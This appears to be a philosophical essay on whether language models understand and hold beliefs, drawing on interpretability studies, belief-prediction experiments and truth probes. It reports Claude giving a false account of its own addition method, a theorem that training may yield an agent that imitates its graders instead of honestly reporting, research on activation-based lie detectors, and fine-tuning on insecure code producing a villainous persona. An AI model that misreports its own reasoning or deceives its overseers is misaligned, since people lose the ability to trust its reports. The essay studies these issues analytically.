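What a behavioural test measures also depends on how its designers define the ability. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines tests of whether a system can tell when two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". The tests used different definitions of this ability and ranked the same models differently. Recent models did well on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes to the context.

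### From memorised sums to a procedure

In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit called the modulus. Hours on a clock have a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on a large table of such sums. At first the network seemed only to memorise them, and it did badly on sums it hadn't seen. One researcher went on holiday, left it training, and returned to find that its accuracy on unseen sums had risen sharply and its internal workings had become simpler. Researchers call this change grokking.

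Neel Nanda and colleagues identified the new procedure in 2023. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The network must then convert the angle back into a number. For a sum a + b, we can give each candidate answer c a score that is highest when its angle matches:

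cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1, but the numbers next to it score 0.87, so a small error could make one of them win. With a modulus of 100, they would score more than 0.99. The network therefore also uses circles that turn faster. On a circle that turns five times as fast, each step is 150°. The neighbours now score badly, but numbers five steps away score well. Adding the scores from both circles makes the right answer stand out:

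| Steps from the right answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

Both before and after the change, the network gives the right answers to the sums it trained on. A tester could tell the two stages apart by giving it new sums, but would have to look inside the network to learn how it solves them.

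### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one pathway through the network used stored associations between sums and answers to estimate a total of around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer must end in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model used neither a complete table of sums nor the carrying procedure.

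The two pathways are quite reliable together, though neither could produce the answer alone. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate can be off by almost five in either direction without changing the answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the carrying method that children learn at school. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. Claude probably learned to give this explanation from texts in which people explain addition.

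People also misdescribe their own skills. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly left. Many good cyclists would deny this, but their mistake doesn't show that they can't ride. Still, someone who has just added two numbers on paper can normally say how she did it, and teachers depend on this when they ask pupils to explain their working. A model's explanation is much weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

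### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds according to what a model has connected.

They use "conceptual understanding" to mean connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Their main evidence is a feature (a pattern of activations) in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge is mentioned in different languages, described in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" or shown in pictures. The feature reached its highest levels only for this bridge, which suggests that it doesn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

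This intervention shows that the feature affects what Claude says, rather than merely correlating with it. Whether the feature is a concept of the bridge depends on what else a concept requires. Some philosophers require that a concept can be applied wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz think the feature may meet this condition, because training kept it to represent the bridge, so its activity is a mistake when Claude is talking about itself.

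State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes. A medical case that Queloz and Beckmann describe in the later paper fits this kind well. Anthropic researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, which a doctor would also ask about.

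The researchers found evidence that Claude hadn't simply learned that these words often occur together. The patient's symptoms activated a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, Claude's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. This is good evidence about how Claude answered one question, but it doesn't show how Claude would diagnose a different patient.

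Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a general rule that connects them, as happened when the small network stopped relying on memorised sums. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues found a similar example in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model converts June to 6 and adds 8 to get 14. Later parts of the network convert 14 to 2, which gives the answer, February. Because the same procedure handles such different questions, we have some reason to expect it to work on new ones.

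Beckmann and Queloz argue that even when a model reaches principled understanding, its general procedures exist alongside cruder methods, such as memorised text and rules of thumb, which makes it harder to say what the model as a whole understands.

### One answer from many mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury with a new panel of jurors each morning. Each panel reads the notes that earlier panels have left on a table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge or sees the whole case, but on the last day the jury has to give one verdict. In a model, the panels are layers of the network, and the table is a shared set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphony, echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels as containing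 many independent voices that Dostoevsky doesn't subordinate to his own view.

They argue that teachers and examiners think of a person's understanding as having a single source, which produces the abilities to do, explain and correct something. This view works fairly well for humans, even though their brains also do many things at once. It fails for language models because their successes and failures can each have several explanations.

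In a 2025 study, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to sort film reviews reliably into positive and negative. Researchers traced its processing and found that it relied on actors' names, some of which appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Swapping one name for another often reversed the classification. The model had therefore sorted the original reviews successfully without a sound procedure for judging what reviewers thought.

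Failure can be just as misleading, because a model may get a task wrong despite having a mechanism that does it correctly. Some models have a mechanism that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its form alone, but they also have mechanisms that respond to whether its statements are plausible. When the latter have more influence on the answer, the model may reject a valid argument because it contains an implausible statement, such as that apples are institutions. In another study, models made mistakes when balancing brackets even though they contained reliable mechanisms for the task. Strengthening those mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

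Before the potemkin study, one of its researchers, Keyon Vafa, worked with other colleagues to train a network to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but some implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to make detours. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas report in forthcoming work that they have found an accurate map in the network's activations. They argue that the network loses track of the taxi's position on unusually long or indirect trips. If they are right, Vafa and his colleagues misidentified why the network navigates unreliably.

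Polyphony also affects what researchers can conclude from looking inside a model. If they find a sound mechanism for a task and later see the model do the task without it, they can't conclude that the model was guessing, because it may have another sound mechanism. In one study, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, and found several sets that had little in common. Finding a crude mechanism also doesn't show that the whole method is crude. For example, Claude's rough guess of "around 92" is part of a good way of adding.

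Queloz and Beckmann apply this to the ABAB poem. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognise the failed rhyme, so they think it is misleading to say there was nothing behind the façade. We can't tell from its answers whether it lacked a mechanism for writing such rhymes, failed to activate one, or had one that other mechanisms overrode.

This is a fair criticism of the word "potemkin", but it doesn't show that GPT-4o understood more than Mancoridis and colleagues thought. Almost any mixture of right and wrong answers could come from a sound mechanism that didn't control the output. To have evidence that this happened, someone would have to find the mechanism, as researchers did for the brackets. Without it, the failure is still some reason to think GPT-4o didn't understand the scheme.

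### A revised definition

Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition on which a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if *sound circuitry*, correctly activated by the case, controls its output. Circuitry is sound for a task if its internal states correspond, and not by accident, to the things that matter to the task and to how those things depend on one another. It must also use this correspondence in a way that would reliably produce correct answers over some stated range of cases.

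The circuitry may consist of several mechanisms that work only in combination, and the model may use different circuitry on different occasions. Anyone who says that a model understands a whole subject has to specify the task and the range of cases. The understanding is deeper if the circuitry is more accurate and general, and firmer if sound circuitry more reliably determines what the model does. The taxi network, for example, has a good map, but the map does not reliably determine how it drives.

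By this definition, Claude probably understood what it was doing when it added 36 and 59, since two rough mechanisms together systematically produced the answer. Yet it gave a false account of how it had added them. The definition allows for this because it treats adding and explaining how one added as separate tasks, but most people would find it odd to say that someone understands what she is doing when she describes it falsely.

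The two philosophers say they are re-engineering the concept of understanding. They want to keep its connection to trust, which they consider indispensable, and drop the assumption that a system which can explain something can also do it. So their definition isn't meant only to report what "understands" already means.

The requirement that success come from a sound procedure seems to make explicit part of how people ordinarily use the word "understands". Teachers already deny that a pupil understands word problems if he adds whenever he sees "more" and subtracts whenever he sees "less", even if this gives him the right answers on today's worksheet. They care about how he gets his answers, though they needn't know anything about his brain. Similarly, "features" and "circuits" describe what carries out the procedure in a neural network, but people can use "understands" correctly without knowing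 about them.

The definition departs from ordinary use when applied to a pocket calculator. The calculator's internal states correspond to digits and carries, it uses them to get correct sums, and they control what it displays. If such circuitry is enough, the calculator understands addition, which few people would say. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that they are defining understanding only for AI models. But then the definition wouldn't explain why a small network that adds by rotating around circles understands addition and a calculator that adds by carrying doesn't.

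A system can also be trustworthy without understanding. For adding two-digit numbers, a table of 10,000 correct sums is as trustworthy as the carrying device, so a shopkeeper has no reason to prefer either. If we say that something understands in order to guide trust, it is unclear why the table shouldn't qualify within that range. Requiring sound circuitry helps mainly when we must trust a system on unchecked cases, which is admittedly the usual situation with language models.

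Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason not to distinguish too sharply between reporting a word's meaning and changing it. Some people tie understanding to successful performance, others to the right internal organisation, and others to a connection with the world through perception and action. Nguyen thinks that many disputes about AI come from these different assumptions, and that people keep revising what such words mean as new systems appear. If so, "understands" may resemble "rheumatism". When doctors found that several diseases caused the symptoms, the existing meaning of "rheumatism" didn't settle how to use the word. Until recently, hardly anyone had to decide whether "understands" applies to something that adds correctly and then fluently describes a method it didn't use.

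## Does their behaviour show that language models have beliefs?

When Claude falsely says that it carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, does it believe that it did? An interpretationist would check whether Claude's other behaviour fits that belief. If Claude believes it carried the 1, it should deny having estimated the total and agree that it would have got 85 if it had forgotten to carry.

In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this test to language models. They asked whether we can predict the models' behaviour well enough by supposing that the models are rational and have certain beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act, but an interpretationist can ignore the representations.

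### A new name for Robespierre

Some people explain what language models write without attributing beliefs to the models. They compare a model to a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because whoever wrote the original page was referring to him, even if the page fell into the machine by accident.

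The view can also explain why some new sentences have meaning. A simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had ever written it, but it still means something because the program took both the names and the sentence structure from human writing.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so GPT-4 can't have copied that use from its training text. In another of their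 tasks, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it, so the things named are new as well as the names.

The interpretationist explanation is that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts GPT-4's answers to further questions, for example that Marion Starlight died in 1794. Lederman and Mahowald think such an explanation is good if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. We don't say that an apple wants to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more.

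They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions. They also assume that models can do these tasks reliably, and leave testing this to others.

One such test would be to run GPT-4 many times from the end of its description, asking each time whom it meant. Louis Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined with him, also fits much of the description. If GPT-4 nearly always named Robespierre, supposing that it meant him would predict its behaviour well. If it named each man half the time, there would be little reason to say it had meant either.

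### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out a much more systematic test of this kind. They estimated how strongly a model believed something from some of its answers, and used the estimate to predict its other answers. They did this for 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine.** Does a patient from an American health survey have chronic kidney disease?
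- **Werewolf**, a game in which players with hidden roles try to find the werewolves among them. Is a certain player a werewolf, given what one of the other players knows?
- **Social science.** Will the average result of an experiment be higher in condition A than in condition B?

For each case, they obtained 16 separate answers from the model. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice between five ranges, and a choice between five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve came in three forms, each with four different thresholds. With a threshold of one third, the model might read one of the following:

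- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs twice as much as screening one who doesn't.
- A bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

Anyone who cares only about average losses and winnings should make the same decision in these cases. If the probability of disease is p, the bet wins 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3.

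Smolin and Wilder supposed that all 16 answers depend on a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. There is one z for each case. The probabilities that the model reports are scattered around z, and the higher z is, the more likely the model is to say yes to a decision. Their formula for decisions uses the logit of a probability, which is the logarithm of the odds:

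logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where βⱼ > 0

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model's answer to decision j is yes. αⱼ measures its general tendency to answer yes, and the slope βⱼ measures how sharply its decision depends on z. Smolin and Wilder estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases. In new cases, they used the three probability reports to estimate z and predict the 13 decisions, and then used the decisions to predict the reports.

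When a prompt (the text given to a model) implies a threshold τⱼ, a single α and β can serve for all three forms:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

Suppose that z is 0.6, the threshold is 1/3 and the model has no general bias towards yes or no, so α is 0. The odds for z are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The odds for the threshold are 0.5, so the odds for z are three times as high. With a slope of 1, the odds of a yes are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. With a slope of 5, the odds are 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, a probability of 243/244. The table gives the probability of a yes for this z and two others.

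| Degree of belief (z) | Slope 1 | Slope 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

So a model with a slope of 1 would refuse the bet a quarter of the time, even though it thinks it is more likely to win than lose. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the belief. People also sometimes fail to act on what they think.

The test is meaningful only if the formula is simple, because with a complicated enough formula, one number could encode any set of answers, for instance by listing them in its decimal digits. Smolin and Wilder ruled this out by requiring a yes to become steadily more likely as z rises. They also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

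### Strong models and weak ones

The nine models tested ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their likelihood of saying yes rose only weakly and erratically with z, whereas the most capable models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold.

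Smolin and Wilder then fitted the formula without one of the three forms of decision, such as the bets, and used it to predict the answers to that form. They also did this leaving out a whole domain, and leaving out a form and a domain together. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others. However, when they estimated z only from the probability reports, the formula accounted for less of the variation in Werewolf decisions if they had fitted it to the other two domains.

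I think this transfer is the most impressive result. If a formula fitted to answers about kidney screening captured only a peculiarity of how a model talks about patients, it would be hard to see why the same formula also works for bets about werewolves. Its success there is much easier to explain if the model's reports and decisions are related in the way that belief and action are.

A critic might reply that a far simpler program could pass the medical part of the test. Suppose a programmer writes a formula that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age and medical history, and has the program output "yes" whenever the risk is above the threshold. The calculated risk would serve perfectly as z, but few people would say that the program believes the patient is ill.

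An interpretationist can answer, as with the thermostat, that the programmer's formula already predicts everything the program does, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve the predictions. Nobody has a comparable formula for GPT-5.6 Terra, which also has to handle the game Werewolf and social science.

### What z is, and what it depends on

Smolin and Wilder's success doesn't mean that "believes" can be translated into words about behaviour, as behaviourists hoped. A z of 0.6 doesn't imply that the model will give any particular answer, because the formula gives only probabilities. Nor does any single answer define z, which is a theoretical quantity fitted to many answers at once, much as a physicist might estimate the strength of a current from several imperfect instruments. In the best models, the answers agree so closely that a single request for a numerical probability gave over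 90% of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers.

The umbrella example showed that what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. The prompts state the payoffs to account for this, but that works only if the model adopts them. A model that disliked gambling might turn down a good bet, and one that thought every elderly patient should have a kidney test might ignore the costs it was given. Some of the weaker models needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be caution about risk, and needn't be irrational. In the strongest model they examined closely, the thresholds estimated from its decisions were close to the stated ones in all three forms, which is good evidence that it had adopted the payoffs.

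Even so, the scale of z depends on treating the reported probabilities as accurate on average. A model might believe to degree 0.6 that a patient is ill but always halve the odds when it reports a probability, so that it says 0.43. It would accept the two-to-one bet whenever its degree of belief was above 1/3, and so whenever its report was above 0.2. A model that reported its beliefs exactly but bet too boldly would behave in the same way. We can't tell from the 16 answers which model we have. When the reports and the decisions both fit the stated thresholds, the simplest hypothesis is that the model neither distorts its reports nor bets too boldly, but only its simplicity favours that hypothesis, and the answers don't prove it.

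Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A representationalist, for example, would want to know whether any state inside the model corresponds to z. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, and they tested this only on single decisions about yes-or-no matters. Their results are still a strong reason to accept that if interpretationism is true, the most capable models probably have beliefs about such things as whether a patient is ill, though the experiment could not show that interpretationism is true.

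### What the assistant says five times

Another approach is to stipulate what "belief" will mean for a particular purpose. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests methods of detecting lies from a model's activations. People usually define a lie as saying something one believes to be false, so the researchers had to specify what a model believes.

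They defined a model's default belief as a stance that its standard assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant and sampled five answers to the same question, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. They also had the model play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They counted any answer that contradicted the default belief as a lie. By this definition, the model lies when it plays the astronomer and says that the Earth doesn't go round the Sun.

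Taken literally, the definition is circular. It explains belief partly by the absence of an incentive to lie, but lying means saying what one *believes* to be false, and an incentive normally works through what someone wants. Dropping that condition would remove the circle. A default belief would then be whatever the standard assistant says five times out of five. Anyone with access to the model can apply this behavioural definition, but it gives the wrong answer in several kinds of cases.

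Suppose a company trains its assistant to tell customers that its products never break. The assistant will say so all five times, regardless of what it says or does when planning for repairs. Five samples can show that the model's answer is consistent, but not why it gives that answer. The definition also ignores everything a model does besides answering the question, so it would attribute a belief in rain to a model that always forecast rain but always advised people to leave their umbrellas at home.

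Chance causes errors too. A model that answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would give the same answer five times in a row once in every 16 attempts, on average. A model that said yes nine times out of ten, perhaps because it was fairly confident, would give five yeses in a row only 59% of the time. In Smolin and Wilder's approach, the second model could simply have a fairly high z.

The definition allows for false beliefs, since an assistant can state a mistake consistently. But von Klinski and colleagues wanted to study knowledge that a model has and then contradicts, so they discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. As a result, every answer in their data that contradicts the default belief is also false.

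The strangest result is that role-play counts as lying. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, because nobody thinks he is vouching for his lines. The researchers knew their usage was unusual but adopted it for safety, since a user sees the same false statement whatever the model's reason for producing it. That is a sensible reason to detect such statements, but not to think the model disbelieves them.

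Models can distinguish vouching for a sentence from merely uttering it, at least when they judge other speakers. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences like this from an imagined speaker called Robin. The models generally recognised that the sentences were odd, but accepted them much more often if Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and the second half was her own comment.

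But the models didn't seem to reach these verdicts by working out what Robin might believe. Their ideas about what she could have had in mind didn't match their judgments of what someone in that position would say. Their written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox, and some mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. A model could therefore know the rule that connects assertion with belief without following it in its own assertions. Anyone who takes the assistant's statements as its beliefs assumes that it follows the rule.

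### Who has the belief?

The role-playing examples also make it unclear who or what would hold the beliefs. The same network can output "the Earth is round" in one conversation and "the Earth is flat" in another, while running thousands of others.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss what has them without first deciding whether they are real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether they are real beliefs too. But the question of what has them arises either way.

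The network itself is one candidate. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. The computer hardware is no better a candidate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and that a single chip can handle several conversations at once.

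One remaining candidate for what you are talking to is the "virtual instance", the network as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. But some services switch networks partway through a conversation, for instance when a hard question calls for a model that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the "thread", the series of virtual instances that carry on the conversation in turn. On his view, you are still talking to the same thing after the switch.

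Beckmann and Butlin argue that virtual instances are the better choice. As a network processes a conversation, it stores numbers for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next token at position 101 involves 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections with the earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these connections join the steps of a conversation much more closely than a shared transcript could.

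This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only the transcript connects one step with the next. It is less clear that an interpretationist should care, because the same network can recompute all the stored numbers from the transcript. Deleting them between two messages would not change what it was likely to output.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a mind might be a persona, a character with a stable way of behaving, such as the helpful assistant. One version ties the persona to a single conversation and the other ties it to the model. Part of their evidence is that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it act like a consistently villainous character in unrelated conversations. If so, identifying the persona may help us predict what a model will do next better than identifying the network would.

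Smolin and Wilder's method can measure how much the choice matters. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, such as whether a player was a werewolf, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which passage the model had written. Answers given after one passage helped predict those given after another, but they usually predicted other answers given after the same passage better.

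For an interpretationist, these results suggest that different beliefs can have different holders. The standard assistant will agree in nearly every conversation that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so we can predict a good deal by attributing that belief to the assistant in general. If a user mentions her sister's birthday, the information may affect only the rest of that conversation, so it makes more sense to attribute the belief to the virtual instance or the thread. And if the persona is the believer, a model playing a flat-earther may be saying exactly what that persona believes. It would still be lying under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, which depends on the beliefs of a different persona, the assistant.

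## What do their internal states show about belief?

Smolin and Wilder predicted many of a model's answers from one hidden number, but they estimated that number from the model's other answers and never looked for it in the network. Reading such a state directly would be useful, because grading a model's answers can't guarantee that it says what it believes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. It describes a system that learns from a human engineer's marks to say whether computer code is correct. If all the engineer's marks in training are right, the system might learn to give either the correct verdict or the verdict the engineer would give, and it would score perfectly either way. The two verdicts differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

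One paper calls an agent honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. The paper proves that if the engineer would make mistakes on some cases outside the training set, and training doesn't favour either of two equally successful agents, then training may produce an agent that imitates the engineer. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it assumes that the agent has beliefs to report. But it gives developers a reason to look for those beliefs inside the network.

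### How to build a truth probe

Researchers usually examine a model's internal states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built probes mainly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose parameters Meta has made public. They began with 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.

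Each of the model's 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Poulis and colleagues needed one list per sentence, so they took the one for the final full stop, by which point the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Each sentence is then a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Training a probe means finding a direction in that space along which the true sentences tend to lie further than the false ones.

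The probe then turns a sentence's position along that direction into a probability that the sentence is true:

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the sentence's list of activations minus the average list for the training sentences, and w is the direction that training finds. Suppose there were only two activations and w were (2, −1). A sentence with h = (1.5, 1) would get 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe would classify it as true. A sentence with h = (−1, 0.5) would get −2.5, and σ(−2.5) is 0.08, so the probe would classify it as false. The points where w · h = 0 form a straight line between the sentences classified as true and those classified as false, or a flat surface when there are thousands of activations.

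Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 of the sentences and tested it on the other 478. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round gives 0. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind.

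### Paris is not in Australia

That success doesn't show that the probes detect truth, let alone belief. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recall that when they added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

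The newer experiments suggest why. Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on plain sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well.

A state that registered only whether the city and the country belong together would produce the early pattern:

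| Sentence | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

If you train a probe on sentences like the first two, you can't tell which of the two properties it has learned to detect. The activations fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth, and a direction that ignores "not" accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and after that the second accounted for more. The model seems to compute partway through the network whether a negated sentence is true.

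Adding negations to the training set is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. To train a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. The true ones tend to be sentences that most Westerners believe, that scientists accept and that anyone can check online. They are probably also more likely to appear in text than their false counterparts. A probe might be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. Researchers would most like to know what a model believes about disputed matters, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, but on those matters the true claims may well not be the ones with these other properties.

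Even a probe that perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones using a model's internal states might be detecting information the model never uses. Neuroscientists had the same worry about place cells, whose activity might have tracked an animal's location without affecting its behaviour.

### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

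A state is accurate if it marks most sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that its true beliefs would help explain why it does so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones.

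Coherence means that the marks fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same mark to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough to identify the model's own beliefs, because a state that tracked something else, such as what most Westerners believe about geography, could also pass the test.

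A uniform state works the same way for every topic, so a probe trained on statements about cities can also detect what the model believes about numbers or plants.

The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the state to decide what to output. Suppose a model reads that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the state. But what a model should do with a belief depends on its goals, as it does for Ann. A model that wanted you to get wet would need the same belief about umbrellas to know to advise against taking one.

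These requirements are claims about what deserves the name "belief", and researchers need some such claim before they can search for the mechanism. Use and coherence come from the ordinary meaning of "belief", or at least from well-known philosophical accounts of it. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a state that took a different form for every topic would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. They acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth, so an interpretationist could still say that the model had beliefs if researchers found no uniform state.

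Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal states partly because they doubted that behaviour could reveal a model's beliefs. Nobody can pay a model its winnings, so they thought offering it bets would be ineffective. Smolin and Wilder's success with hypothetical bets suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic, at least about the strongest recent models.

### One truth signal or several?

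A study from February 2026 provides an example of a state that meets some of the requirements and apparently fails another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, with five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level;
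- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C;
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information".

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also worked well on the other four, which looks like strong evidence for a uniform truth signal. Two of the kinds make it less clear what the signal is. Someone who knows the novel can say correctly that Frodo carried the ring without believing that he existed. Nobody can tell whether "I told the jury the correct information" is true without knowing who is speaking, so labelling it true means only that such conduct is right. A probe that works on all five kinds may be detecting something broader than truth, such as whether a statement is acceptable.

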